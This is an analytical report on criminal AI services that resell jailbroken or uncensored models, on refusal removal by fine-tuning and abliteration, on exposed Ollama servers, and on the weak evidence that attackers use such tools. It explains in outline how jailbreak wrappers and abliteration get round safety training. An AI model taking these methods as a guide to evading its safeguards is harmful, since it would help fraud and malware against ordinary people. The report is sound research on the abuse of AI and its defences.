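ThreatDown exaggerates when it says that tools like Kriminal give anyone "frontier AI" for the price of a Netflix subscription. xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025 and Grok 4 that July, so neither was among the leading models by August 2026. Both were still far more capable than the models behind most of the services Lin and colleagues had tested, and a customer who only wanted fraudulent emails would hardly have noticed the difference between them and a leading model.

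The link to Claude is much less certain. Kriminal offered Claude for long documents at 15 cents a message, under the label "Cipher", but its code doesn't show how it obtained access. The supplier list that ThreatDown reproduces includes no Anthropic account, and its entry for OpenRouter lists only the Mistral and Llama models. Kriminal might have bought access from another reseller or used a stolen key. Or it might have charged extra for Claude while supplying a cheaper model.

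SecureWorld notes that the chatbot's answers didn't support the link to Claude the way they supported the link to Grok. ThreatDown acknowledges that the source of Claude is unknown, but later in the article states without qualification that Claude handles long documents.

### Paying extra for an ordinary model

In December 2026, Russian researchers from the security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University reported finding another ordinary model behind a criminal brand. *В даркнете начали продавать нейросети под видом специального ИИ для взломов* (2026), an article in the business daily Vedomosti, reports experts' view that dark web buyers are overpaying for ordinary, safe models.

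Открытые системы's *В даркнете обычные языковые модели продают под видом «хакерского ИИ»* (2026) reports that sellers were charging $60 to $700 for general-purpose models that they presented as unrestricted AI. Researchers studied the leaked source code of one service and found an open Mistral model that based its answers on publicly available articles about cybersecurity. The advertised abilities to generate polymorphic malware and to automatically scan a computer's ports for exposed services were made up.

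Source code is the best evidence in these cases because it shows how the service worked, not just what somebody said about it. It can also reveal missing features, whereas a researcher who only chats with a bot may get a plausible report of a scan that never took place.

CNews' *Начинающим злоумышленникам продают обычные нейросети под видом хакерского ПО* (2026) identifies the service as WormGPT and the model as Mistral-7B. Mistral released that model in September 2023, after the first WormGPT had closed, so this must be a later service with the same name. None of the Russian reports connects it with WormGPT 4 or the bot that xzin0vich sold.

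About 200 of the service's more than 4,000 registered users had paid, though the share may have differed at other services.

If the 200 buyers only wanted the model, they overpaid, because Mistral-7B is free to download and runs on a good home computer. But Oleg Skulkin of the Russian security company BI.ZONE says the main customers for these services are beginners. A ready-made service saves them from having to bypass a model's restrictions or install one themselves.

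Skulkin puts ordinary subscriptions at $20 to $50 a month and premium ones at $200 to $350, with the most expensive reaching $1,000. A beginner might reasonably pay $20 for convenience, but anyone who paid several hundred dollars for a malware generator that didn't exist was cheated.

### What a provider can do, and how a seller can respond

A provider can look for patterns in the requests that a wrapper sends it. ThreatDown found that Kriminal sent the same block of instructions with every request. xAI could search for that text and find the accounts using it, unless the operators changed the wording. The bot that keanu sold switched to a new system prompt within days, so a provider would also need to look for less obvious signs, such as one account sending criminal requests on behalf of many people.

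Kriminal used Google Cloud for hosting, Cloudflare to handle its traffic and NowPayments to collect cryptocurrency. None of these companies could see the whole operation, so ThreatDown expects that a takedown would require a dozen separate complaints.

xAI was in a stronger position to intervene than this suggests, because a model provider receives each request, while a payment company may not know what a customer has bought. Kriminal's operators said xAI supplied the main engine for everything their chatbot did. Closing their xAI account would have stopped most of the service, at least until they found a replacement.

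Google disabled the accounts and projects it linked to Xanthorox. xAI had clear grounds to do the same against Kriminal. Its usage policy, updated on 14 August 2026, prohibits jailbreaking Grok and reselling its output, according to SiliconANGLE's *Criminal AI tool Kriminal is mostly just Grok with a jailbreak* (2026). When that article appeared five days later, xAI had not said publicly whether it had taken action against Kriminal's accounts.

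Training a model to resist a particular jailbreak affects everyone who relies on that jailbreak, whereas closing an account stops only one seller. Google says it uses what it learns from abuse to improve Gemini and its classifiers, the separate programs that screen for harmful requests. But SecureWorld quotes Anthropic as acknowledging that "perfect jailbreak resistance is not currently possible for any model provider".

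Sellers can also change model providers. Kriminal already had an account with OpenRouter, so its operators might have been able to replace Grok with Mistral Large or Llama 3.3 fairly quickly. If a provider closes a seller's account, the seller may therefore just move to a competitor, unless the companies share what they know.

The trade in stolen API keys makes enforcement harder still, because a seller whose key has been cancelled can buy another. Google says attackers supply this market partly by breaking into poorly secured open-source AI tools, but it doesn't say Xanthorox got its access this way.

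Aviv Nahum, chief executive of the security company Above Security, told SiliconANGLE that defenders shouldn't spend much time working out which model produced an attack, and should look instead at whose identity the attacker is using and what it gives access to. That is good advice for a company protecting its own network, since a fraudulent email does the same damage whichever model wrote it. But the company that makes the model can't close the account or fix the weakness until somebody works out that its model is involved.

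## Open-weight models altered to stop refusing

Thousands of free models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models, meet the central condition of Unit 42's definition of a malicious LLM, because their makers removed the safety constraints by changing the parameters of open-weight models. Nobody has shown that WormGPT 4 or KawaiiGPT meets the definition.

Open-weight models altered to stop refusing fit only part of Unit 42's definition of malicious LLMs. Unit 42 also describes malicious LLMs as "built or adapted specifically for offensive purposes", but far more publishers advertise uncensored models for sexual role-play than for hacking.

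### Fine-tuning and abliteration

A model learns to refuse from examples, and training it on further examples can undo this. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of training material. Some datasets contain ordinary conversations with the refusals removed, so the model learns to always answer. Others contain harmful text or code, which may also teach the model things it didn't know. Neither kind has to be expensive. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, cites a team that removed most of the protections from a model with 70 billion parameters for less than $200.

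Abliteration stops a model from refusing without retraining it. While a model processes a request, it represents the text as long lists of numbers, and researchers have found that one pattern in those numbers largely controls whether the model refuses. Abliteration edits the model's parameters so that this pattern no longer forms. The edit doesn't make the model any better at writing exploits, but the user no longer needs a jailbreak to get them.

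### How researchers counted 11,598 uncensored models

Zilong Lin, who had led the *Malla* study of criminal services, wanted to know how many uncensored models were available. Hugging Face hosted more than 700,000 language models in June 2024, too many to test individually. Installing them one after another, at ten minutes each, would have taken over 13 years. Lin could not rely on the models' descriptions instead, because many of them leave out how the maker trained the model.

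Lin and colleagues therefore looked at how models were related. They collected 17,104 models and 1,309 training datasets and built a graph that linked each item to any it was made from. If a model descends from an uncensored model and its maker trained it on harmful data, it is probably uncensored too, even if its description doesn't say so. The team labelled 1,218 uncensored models, 1,218 censored ones and 171 datasets by reading their descriptions. They then trained a neural network to label the rest, using each item's description and those of its relatives in the graph.

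The network agreed with the team's labels for about 99 percent of the models held back from training, while a simple search for telltale words agreed for 74 percent. These figures measure agreement with what developers wrote about their models, which may not match how the models behave.

The network classed 11,598 of the 17,104 models, or roughly two thirds, as uncensored. About 92 percent of the collection came from searches for words such as "uncensored" and "lewd", so this share can't be generalized to all models on Hugging Face.

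The total also counts many models several times, because publishers often release the same model in several compressed sizes. Compressed versions store the parameters less precisely so that the model fits on a smaller computer. They account for 8,647 entries, about three quarters of the total, and without them the count falls to about 2,950. The team identified 1,620 models that developers had trained or fine-tuned on uncensored data, 744 that combined the parameters of several models, and only 548 abliterated ones.

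To check whether the models classed as uncensored behaved that way, the researchers put 55 harmful requests to 84 of them and to 22 censored models. They report that all 84 were correctly classed. On average, these models answered 69 percent of the requests, compared with 23 percent for the censored models. For requests about malware, the figures were 89 and 30 percent. "Uncensored" is therefore a matter of degree, since these models still refused nearly a third of the requests.

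The team picked 12 models made by each of four methods and added the models they descended from, so the 84 weren't a simple random sample either. The 69 percent is therefore a poor estimate for the whole collection, but the sample allows a useful comparison of the methods.

| How the maker produced the model | Harmful requests answered by the original | Answered by the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Training or fine-tuning on uncensored data | 21% | 78% |
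| Abliteration | 13% | 68% |
| Merging several models | 62% | 66% |
| Compression | 72% | 68% |

Only fine-tuning and abliteration removed refusals. Most of the merged and compressed models were built from models that already answered instead of refusing. With 12 models per method, the gap between fine-tuning and abliteration could easily be due to chance.

### Downloads of models that nobody altered

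Several of the most downloaded models in the study had not been altered. Mistral-7B-v0.1 comes first, with almost 20 million downloads. It is a base model, which has learned to continue text but has not been trained to behave as an assistant, and Mistral published it without safeguards. GPT-J, the model reportedly behind the first WormGPT, is also in the top ten, as are three other base models from the GPT-Neo family.

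These five base models account for about 50 million downloads, more than a quarter of the roughly 179 million implied by the study's average of 15,461 per model. None of the ten most downloaded models has "uncensored" in its name. Researchers and companies download base models for ordinary purposes, such as building their own assistants, so download counts don't measure how many people wanted a model that wouldn't refuse.

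Base models could arguably still be included in the count, because a criminal who wants a phishing email doesn't care whether somebody removed a model's refusals or never added them. But the distinction matters for policy, because a ban on altering models would not affect a model that its developer released without safeguards.

### More role-play than hacking

Lin and colleagues also searched the models' descriptions and found 3,446 models advertised for sexual or other adult role-play, 807 for unrestricted coding and 413 for offensive cybersecurity. A model could appear in more than one category.

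The team traced 52 web services to uncensored models. Of these, 37 offered adult role-play and ten offered help with hacking or malicious code. On GitHub, the team found 229 open-source applications built on these models, most of them for harmless purposes. It considered 14 malicious, all of them for role-play or storytelling.

The paper counts adult role-play and storytelling among its "cybercriminal activities". Some of this material sexualises children, but erotic fiction about adults is legal in many countries. The study's much smaller hacking categories are more relevant as evidence about malware and fraud.

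The best evidence of criminal interest comes from the underground forums Hack Forums, XSS and BreachForums. Among 16,106 listings, the team found 32 about uncensored models. Twenty promoted applications, including WormGPT. In the other 12, experienced users explained how to run such models at home as substitutes for commercial services like WormGPT and FraudGPT, and some shared scripts. One described a self-hosted "DarkGPT" for writing malicious code.

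The team found only 32 listings, but it searched for the names of models it had already identified, so it would have missed conversations that named no model or took place in private. The listings show that some criminals knew about the free alternative, but not how many used it.

### Compliance before and after alteration

Sokhansanj's study, published in October 2025, gives a second estimate of how much alteration changes a model. It covers 8,608 Hugging Face repositories found with search terms such as "uncensored", "unfiltered" and "roleplay", up to 9 September 2025. Together they had at least 43.1 million downloads, only slightly more than the 38.4 million for one popular unaltered model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

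Sokhansanj tested 20 altered models and five unaltered ones on 50 unsafe requests. On average, the altered models complied with 80.0 percent of the requests and the unaltered ones with 19.2 percent. Larger models didn't comply more often, and some with 14 billion parameters matched or exceeded others with 70 billion. For requests classed as harmful instructions, such as writing a phishing script, compliance rose from almost zero to more than 75 percent.

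These results are close to those of Lin and colleagues, although the two studies used different requests and models. It seems safe to conclude that the alterations work. It is less clear how much they help criminals, partly because many of the 50 requests had nothing to do with ordinary crime. Some tested Chinese or European regulations, so a poem praising Tibetan independence counted as unsafe. Partial answers also counted as compliance.

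Sokhansanj also concludes that users can remove refusals without losing capability, because only about 3 percent of the altered models' answers were errors or nonsense. That shows the answers were coherent, but Sokhansanj didn't check whether the advice was correct or the code worked. FreedomGPT's open-weight model, which Lin and colleagues tested for the *Malla* study, seldom refused but mostly failed to write code that compiled. Current open-weight models are much better at programming, but researchers still need to test separately whether a model will write malware and whether it can write it well.

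### What a home computer can run

Uncensored models are easy to find, as Cisco Talos points out, but a better model usually needs a more powerful computer. The most common size in Sokhansanj's collection is about eight billion parameters. At the usual two bytes per parameter, a model that size takes up 16 gigabytes, which fits on a good gaming graphics card. A model with a trillion parameters, like the Kimi-K2 that KawaiiGPT reportedly used, would need about 500 gigabytes even when compressed to half a byte per parameter.

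Talos concludes that these hardware limits, and the many scams among sellers of criminal AI, have led many criminals to jailbreak legitimate models instead. This would help explain why so many of the services researchers have examined were wrappers. Talos also warns that downloaded models can contain hidden code, because the common file format for models allows it, and researchers have found malware in models on Hugging Face.

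The limits have loosened since Talos wrote this. In *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report carried by the station WYSU, Noam Schwartz of the AI security company Alice says that anyone with a $400 laptop can now make an abliterated model and run it. According to the same report, open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones. But the open-weight models that come closest to the frontier need far more memory than a $400 laptop has, so Schwartz's claim applies only to smaller models.

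Someone without the hardware can now pay for access instead. In October 2025 Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter, the intermediary that Kriminal later used. By September 2026 a start-up called Abliteration AI was making money from altered models, and its service would help security teams but also create new risks of misuse, according to heise online's *Abliteration AI verdient Geld mit enthemmten KI-Modellen* (2026). The company offers an altered version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 to security testers, content moderators and defence contractors, according to its page *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*.

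The company promises on the page not to retain customers' data by default. This suits a security team with confidential work but would also suit a criminal. Unlike someone who publishes a model file, the company can still turn a customer away or close an account.

### Recent use, and the case for lawful use

Abliteration has become much more common since Lin and colleagues counted 548 examples. NPR found more than 6,000 abliterated models on Hugging Face in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. Lin and colleagues put compressed versions in a separate category, so their count isn't directly comparable with NPR's. The increase is partly due to Heretic, a program that automates abliteration and can finish in a few minutes.

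Much less is known about what people do with these models, since nobody can monitor a model that runs on a private computer. NPR calls the evidence anecdotal. Several accounts on X said they had used abliterated models to make pornography. A member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives. In the example closest to cybercrime, a forum user wanted an AI that would make scam calls, and another user recommended Heretic. NPR doesn't report whether the first user took the advice or whether any calls followed.

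Schwartz told NPR that models without guardrails also have legitimate uses, such as cybersecurity research and catching criminals. Samuel Hunter of NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium, said police might use one to simulate attacks. An ordinary assistant may refuse to give such users what they need, such as phishing emails for training a phishing filter.

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, told NPR that AI models are tools and that a few large companies shouldn't decide what everyone may ask them. Weidmann also fears that the powerful will keep their power permanently if they alone have unrestricted models.

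The argument about lawful professional use is strong, but it doesn't require that everyone have access. A hosted service could check who its customers are, although that would give the operator some of the control Weidmann objects to. Weidmann's argument does justify open access, but it is harder to weigh against the risks because evidence of how useful these models are to criminals is limited.

### The 175,000 exposed servers

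In January 2026 the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported on another supply of AI outside the control of the large providers. They had looked for computers running Ollama, a free program for using open-weight models. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but owners can open it to the internet, deliberately or by mistake. *Silent Brothers*, from SentinelOne's research team SentinelLABS, reports 175,108 exposed computers in 130 countries over 293 days. About 23,000 of them formed a stable core that produced most of the activity, and more than a third appeared only once.

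Anyone who finds one of these servers may be able to use its model without an account, leaving the owner to pay for the electricity. Nearly half of the servers also advertised the ability to operate other software. SentinelLABS considers this the most serious risk because an outsider might get the model to run programs or reveal private files.

Most of the exposed servers ran ordinary models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The researchers found at least 201 servers, or roughly one in 870, where the system prompt contained instructions to ignore the model's safeguards. They could see only some of the prompts, so the true number is probably higher. But a system prompt doesn't change a model's parameters, so these cases are closer to jailbreaks than to abliteration. The study didn't count models with altered parameters.

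SentinelLABS describes what attackers could do with the servers but reports no specific crime committed with one. Reuters' *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn* refers to "potentially illicit use cases". An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Open-Source AI Models Exploited for Criminal Activities Due to Security Flaws* (2026) states that hackers are exploiting thousands of models for scams, phishing and other crimes, but the published study doesn't support that claim.

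A few laboratories decide which models the world runs, but thousands of separate owners are responsible for running them, many on home connections. SentinelLABS calls this a "governance inversion". No single company can switch the servers off, so the laboratories' decisions before release matter a great deal, which is also the premise of Unit 42's advice.

### Can developers build in safeguards that last?

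Unit 42 wants safety training to be mandatory before release. Most large developers already train their models to refuse harmful requests, but abliteration undid much of that training in Lin and colleagues' tests. More training of the same kind would protect people who use the original model, but it would do little to stop someone who alters the model.

Unit 42's demand for "inherent safety mechanisms" in open models makes more sense if it means mechanisms that survive alteration. Researchers have proposed several ways to train a model so that later tampering either fails or ruins the model. But they tested these methods against different attacks and measured success differently, so nobody could tell which worked best. *TamperBench* (2026) was the first standard test, and applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models.

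Defences against these alterations have had discouraging results so far. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) found that five safeguards made harmful fine-tuning less effective but left the model vulnerable to abliteration. Abliteration still succeeded 67 percent of the time after the researchers added a defence designed against it. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compared recent open-weight models with their predecessors and found that the newer models were not uniformly harder to abliterate.

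A developer could instead leave dangerous material out of the training data, so the model can provide less of it once its refusals are removed. NPR cites early research suggesting that this reduces harmful answers about biological weapons. This approach would probably work less well for cybercrime. A model that can encrypt files, log in to remote computers and write a persuasive business email has most of the skills that Unit 42 tested in WormGPT 4 and KawaiiGPT, and removing those skills would make it much less useful to honest programmers and office workers.

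Unit 42's other proposal, testing before release, is more promising, provided that the testers remove the refusals first, because testing whether the original model refuses would reveal little about what criminals could do with an altered copy. Testing the altered copy would show how capable it is at tasks such as finding software flaws, and the developer could then decide whether to publish the parameters. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes something similar, with several levels of openness that depend on a risk assessment and demonstrated safety. It found no commonly adopted standard for making such decisions.

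None of this would affect models that people have already downloaded, such as the three-year-old Mistral-7B behind one of the later WormGPT services. Better safeguards in new models would still make it more expensive for criminals to get the newest capabilities.

In Aaj News' *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn*, Rachel Adams of the Global Centre on AI Governance says she thinks laboratories aren't responsible for every misuse of an open model, but should anticipate foreseeable harm, document the risks and supply tools to reduce them. Meta wouldn't discuss developers' responsibilities with the reporters and pointed to its protection tools and its guide to responsible use. Such tools help companies that want a safe product, but criminals can leave them out.

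### What hosting sites can remove

Hosting sites can act after a model is released, and they would have to deal with relatively few accounts. Sokhansanj found that 20 accounts were responsible for 86 percent of downloads of altered models, and five for 61 percent. If Hugging Face removed those accounts, most users would at least have to look elsewhere.

Lin and colleagues found that a third of the uncensored models they had identified on Hugging Face were also available on at least one of five other sites. They reported their findings to all six sites, and two of the smaller ones, OpenCSG and WiseModel, promised to improve their services. At the time, Hugging Face acted mainly on users' reports, and only about 17 percent of the uncensored models carried its label for content not suitable for all audiences.

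Hugging Face has since removed at least one model marketed for cyberattacks, but many others remained in November 2026, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), published in Transformer. In July, the site hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored". Stokel-Walker questions how Hugging Face applies its content policy, an issue that has become more pressing since Nvidia bought the company.

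Removing models that their publishers market for attacks is easier to defend than removing every model tagged "uncensored", which would also affect security researchers and many writers of erotic fiction. But the narrower policy would leave up general-purpose uncensored models, which will also write phishing emails. A publisher could also keep the same model online by changing its description.

A broader ban would mostly inconvenience beginners, who depend on finding a model that someone else has already altered. More experienced users could download an ordinary open-weight model and alter it themselves. Weidmann told NPR that he was already working to keep Heretic available in case the hosting sites removed abliterated models.

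## MessiahGPT and Luciferus, advertised in 2026

Free uncensored models have not ended the subscription business that Unit 42 described. *Weaponized AI*, published in August 2026 by the American security company Trellix, describes MessiahGPT, a service with plans from $8 a month. In September the British company Sophos described Luciferus, whose seller asked $35 a month on a crime forum and $22 on a website. The cheapest plans for both cost less than the $50 a month charged for WormGPT 4 a year earlier. There is even less public evidence that these products work than there was for WormGPT 4.

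### MessiahGPT

MessiahGPT's operator advertised it on BreachForums and ran a public website and a Telegram community. Visitors could send 50 queries without paying or registering. The operator accepted only cryptocurrency for the paid plans and did not check customers' identities.

The operator promised ransomware, data-stealing programs, rootkits (which hide an intruder's presence on a computer) and crypters (which disguise malware from antivirus products). The advert also offered phishing kits, scripts for manipulating people, guides to card fraud, and help with physical attacks and explosives. The operator included a table comparing MessiahGPT with ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Mistral-Large, and claimed that only MessiahGPT produced output in every category. The comparison measured only whether a model produced output, so any uncensored model could come first even if its code was bad.

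The pitch on the public website is milder. Ticong (2026), in *‘MessiahGPT’ AI Service Promises Ransomware, Phishing Kits, and Malware*, reports that it mentions coding, penetration testing and research using public sources. KawaiiGPT's maker also used the penetration-testing label.

Trellix read the advert and saw that the site was live, but reports no test of its own. Fifty free queries would have been enough to repeat several requests and try the resulting code. The company may have had legal or policy reasons not to use the service.

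MessiahGPT's operator claims to have trained the model from scratch on dark web archives, leaked documents, manuals and unfiltered text from the internet. It supposedly contains 128 experts, 16 of which process each fragment of text. Trellix states that MessiahGPT is "not a jailbreak prompt applied to an existing commercial model", but also calls the operator's technical claims unverifiable, which means nobody outside the service can rule out a jailbreak. Antipov (2026), in *ChatGPT для плохих парней*, is more careful and treats only the working site and its promotion as confirmed.

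The price also makes the claim hard to believe. DeepSeek put the computing cost of V3's final training run at about $5.6 million. A thousand customers paying $8 a month would take 58 years to cover that, not counting the cost of running the model. A smaller model would have cost less to train.

Cybersecurity Dive reports that hackers whom Accenture and Google Cloud cited in a talk at the Black Hat security conference had used MessiahGPT. Its only detail is that someone advertised the service on an English-language forum in July, which isn't evidence that anyone used it.

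### Luciferus

Sophos found the Luciferus advert on 24 August on Exploit, a forum where the first WormGPT was also advertised. The Luciferus seller, "Optimus_Prime", had joined the forum in April and written 21 posts (Markovic, 2026, *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude*). The plans' names and prices on the forum differed from those on the service's own website.

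| Forum plan | Price per month | Website plan | Listed price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inquisitor | $35 | Junior | $22 |
| Archdevil | $55 | Middle | $34.75 |
| Prince of Darkness | $75 | Pro | $47.14 |

Sophos pointed out the discrepancy but didn't explain it. If the plans correspond in order, each website price is about 37 percent below the forum price. This even gap suggests a single discount or a currency conversion, which would also explain the odd cents. The forum advert also offered a private model trained on the buyer's own data and priced according to the buyer's needs, which the website didn't mention.

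The seller marketed Luciferus as a replacement for jailbreaks of ChatGPT and Claude, which the AI companies can block. Sophos seems to accept this, describing Luciferus as apparently "a more stable option". The argument is reasonable, but it assumes the seller really runs the model. Customers would also depend on an anonymous person with a four-month-old forum account instead of a large AI company.

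Sophos used the Junior plan to request a simple remote access trojan, a program that lets an attacker control someone else's computer. The tool returned source code with an explanation in Russian. This shows that the service existed and complied with one plainly malicious request. The researchers did not run the code, so the test doesn't show whether it worked or could get past antivirus software. Simple examples of such programs are easy to find online.

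The seller claims that Luciferus is a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters. Sophos could not verify this and assessed "with low confidence" that it was built on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Markovic doesn't say what the assessment is based on, but it is plausible because the security company ReliaQuest has seen criminals' preferences shift towards uncensored open-weight models such as Qwen.

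If Luciferus runs on Qwen, Markovic is wrong to include it among tools built without safeguards from the start. Alibaba trains Qwen's chat models to refuse harmful requests, so somebody would have had to remove or bypass those refusals.

### DIG AI, free through Tor

Anyone with the Tor browser, which opens dark web sites, can use DIG AI without a subscription or an account. The security company Resecurity first noticed it on 29 September 2025, two days after the WormGPT 4 sales campaigns began. On 18 December, Paganini (2025) summarised Resecurity's published findings in *DIG AI*.

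Resecurity's account in Help Net Security's *DIG AI* (2025) describes numerous tests on subjects such as explosives, drugs and fraud. DIG AI also wrote malicious scripts, including some for planting backdoors in vulnerable web applications. Resecurity judged the output good enough for practical use, but describes no trial against a target. Some longer coding tasks took three to five minutes, which Resecurity interpreted as a sign of limited computing power.

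DIG AI's creator, "Pitch", has said that it is based on "ChatGPT Turbo". According to Red Hot Cyber, an Italian security site, Pitch also says that it runs on its own infrastructure without outside cloud services. These claims conflict because OpenAI has not released the parameters of its Turbo models. Pitch may run only the website and send requests elsewhere, or one of the claims may be false.

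The administrator also boasted of about 10,000 requests in the first 24 hours. That is roughly seven a minute, which could come from thousands of curious visitors or a few automated scripts. Pitch runs a dark web marketplace where DIG AI is promoted, so the free chatbot may be meant to attract customers for other goods.

### Comparing the offers

| | MessiahGPT | Luciferus | DIG AI |
|---|---|---|---|
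| Lowest price | $8 a month | $22 on the website, $35 on the forum | Free |
| Free trial | 50 queries | None reported | Not needed |
| Payment | Cryptocurrency only | Not reported | None |
| Main claim | Complete malware, phishing kits, fraud guides | Answers without moral or ethical restrictions | Uncensored answers |
| Claimed model | Trained from scratch | Proprietary, 120 billion parameters | "ChatGPT Turbo" |
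| Published test | None by Trellix | One malware request, code not run | Many requests by Resecurity |

MessiahGPT and Luciferus may not be better value than WormGPT 4, despite their lower prices. WormGPT 4 promised unlimited use, while the published accounts of the other two don't specify how many messages their cheapest plans include.

MessiahGPT's free trial is probably its best selling point. Buyers in this market have often paid for services they never received, and a trial lets them see a response from the model before sending cryptocurrency they are unlikely to get back. But a seller could use a better model for the trial than for the paid plan.

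### Halcyon's count of the wider market

Halcyon, which sells ransomware protection, tried to measure the whole trade. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cyber official who heads its Ransomware Research Center, presented the results at the Infosecurity Europe conference on 2 June 2026. Muncaster (2026), in *Infosecurity Europe*, reports that the team analysed 4,000 entries, 77 Telegram channels, 20 dark web forums and five underground markets. Relevant posts rose from 38 in December 2025 to 1,486 in February 2026.

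It isn't clear which posts Halcyon counted. Muncaster refers to posts mentioning AI-powered tools, CSO Online's *AI tools becoming hot commodities on ransomware marketplaces* (2026) calls them "AI utility posts", and Computer Weekly's *The ‘year of AI’* (2026) describes them as posts about AI. None of the three explains whether Halcyon excluded repeated adverts, questions or complaints about scams from the count.

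The December figure is suspiciously low, at about one post for every three channels, forums and markets, only a month after Unit 42 described sellers advertising on Telegram and underground forums. Lin and colleagues had also collected listings for AI hacking tools in 2023, yet Computer Weekly reports Kaiser as saying that dark web forums had almost no mention of them before 2026. Halcyon may have changed its sources or search terms between December and February. Even if it didn't, growth from such a small base is weak evidence of the long-term trend.

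Other companies reported much slower growth. Resecurity reported that mentions and use of malicious AI tools on criminal forums rose more than 200 percent over 2024 and 2025. The security company Bitsight found that discussion of AI agents had risen 67 percent, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans*. The three companies counted different things, so their figures don't establish how fast the market grew.

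Halcyon's Kaiser divided what is for sale into four categories: malicious LLMs, identity fraud with faked voices and faces, AI-assisted malware and infrastructure, and jailbroken or stolen AI services. The last category was the largest and cheapest, with stolen ChatGPT accounts from 10 cents. Trellix found a buyer offering between 50 cents and $35 for stolen Claude logins, depending on the subscription and how much of its allowance remained.

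Sellers of malicious LLMs therefore compete with people who sell stolen access to better models. The model behind a stolen account still refuses harmful requests, so the buyer needs a jailbreak or requests that look innocent, and the account's owner may notice and lock the buyer out. Luciferus' seller offered a way around the refusals. Pogorelec describes another product, an autonomous hacking tool that is sold on criminal forums and runs on stolen API keys.

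Kaiser also described sellers who offer free tiers and several price levels, and who use Telegram bots to handle orders and customer service. The bot can keep running if the police close a website. The self-described official WormGPT channel had more than 15,000 members and announced that its latest version, Kriminal, would be free. But CSO Online reports that some operators using the WormGPT name take payment and provide nothing. Rival criminals also stole credentials from one WormGPT service and posted them on the forum that had originally sold access to it.

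### Why an advert is weak evidence

Posting an advert costs little, the seller chooses the examples, and buyers may receive nothing, as happened to some FraudGPT customers. Ciancaglini and Sancho found a site trading on the WormGPT name that claimed to have raised over $3 million from 147 investors. They are suspicious of the claim. The sum is more than 100 times the payments Lin and colleagues traced to the first WormGPT.

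Repeated adverts are also weak evidence that a service has customers. Trellix suggests that a Telegram service called DarkGPT probably earns enough to justify its repeated adverts, but reposting a message on Telegram is almost free. The company concludes that the services it found are "in active use" among criminals, but it identifies no customer of DarkGPT or MessiahGPT.

Adverts are more believable when they admit a limitation, because a seller has no obvious reason to invent a warning that could put off customers. Trellix also describes APEX AI, which supposedly turns the name of a target's website into a complete plan for a ransomware attack. Trellix researcher Jambul Tologonov told Cybersecurity Dive that it could give such a plan to someone who wouldn't know where to begin. The seller of a $100-a-month service that is probably its successor, however, warns that serious work requires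 skill with AI and turns away buyers who expect finished malware from one prompt.

Offers to spend money, such as the one from the buyer of Claude logins, are somewhat better evidence of demand because the poster expects to pay. Sophos (2026) also reports that since January more criminals have been trying to hire or work with people who can use AI for them.

To learn what a product can do, researchers would have to buy it, run the code it writes, and compare the results with an ordinary model's. They would also have to repeat the test months later, in case the seller had changed the backend model. Payment records would be better evidence of sales, but not evidence that the seller delivered the product.

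Adverts can also make AI-assisted crime look less serious than it is. Check Point Research (2026) found that most forum activity came from relatively unsophisticated people, while more capable attackers left far fewer traces there. A count of adverts would miss an attacker who quietly uses an ordinary coding assistant.

Victims could show that an attack did damage, but they seldom know which model, if any, the attacker used. Attackers' own computers can provide that evidence. *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that SOCRadar found AI chats on seven exposed servers linked to affiliates of two ransomware groups, alongside stolen credentials and 46 versions of file-encrypting software.

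## What attackers were found using

In November 2025, Unit 42 wrote that attackers were "actively using" malicious LLMs, citing sales and user counts but no victims. The statement is probably true in the weak sense that people paid for such services and typed requests into them. Showing that anybody used one successfully against a victim would take an attacker's chat logs, an AI company's record of the requests, or malware traceable to a particular service.

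Investigators have since published a good deal of evidence about the use of AI in real attacks, much of it from Unit 42. The main models they identified were Claude, DeepSeek and Zhipu GLM, which people also use for ordinary work.

### The 405 malware samples

On 25 August 2026 Unit 42 published the closest thing to a measurement of what attackers use. It collected 405 different files from VirusTotal, published research and WildFire, a Palo Alto Networks service that runs suspicious files in isolation to see what they do. It then checked whether any had appeared on customers' computers running the company's security software.

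Twelve of them had, or 3 percent. Roughly 15 to 20 appeared among the files that customers' firewalls and computers had sent to WildFire. All 12 files set off alerts, and Unit 42 says its products blocked every sample sent to a customer.

| Malware on customers' machines | Files | Connection with AI |
|---|---|---|
| FunkSec ransomware | 8 | Several researchers think a language model helped write it |
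| Recipe Lister, a fake recipe program with a backdoor | 1 | Unit 42 calls it a "trojanized AI application" but describes no AI function |
| Oyster backdoor, disguised as a Dropbox installer | 1 | Unit 42 says attackers use AI to write this kind of delivery code |
| Rhadamanthys, which steals data | 1 | Earlier reporting tied it to an AI-assisted chain of infection |
| A file posing as part of a Chinese security product | 1 | It arrived alongside lures that used AI brands |

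Unit 42 reports seven FunkSec variants in its text but lists eight among the 12 files. Eight is consistent with the total of 12, since each of the other families contributed one file.

FunkSec is also the best candidate in the table for malware written with a language model's help. Unit 42 takes the developer's pace of seven builds in six days in January 2025 as a sign of AI assistance. That is weak evidence, because a programmer making small changes can easily compile several versions in a day. Unit 42 doesn't say which model the developer may have used.

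The 3 percent figure depends heavily on what Unit 42 chose to include. A file qualified if AI played a part in how it worked, how it reached victims or how its makers branded it. The count therefore included ransomware driven by a language model, but also ordinary cryptocurrency miners with "ChatGPT" in the file name.

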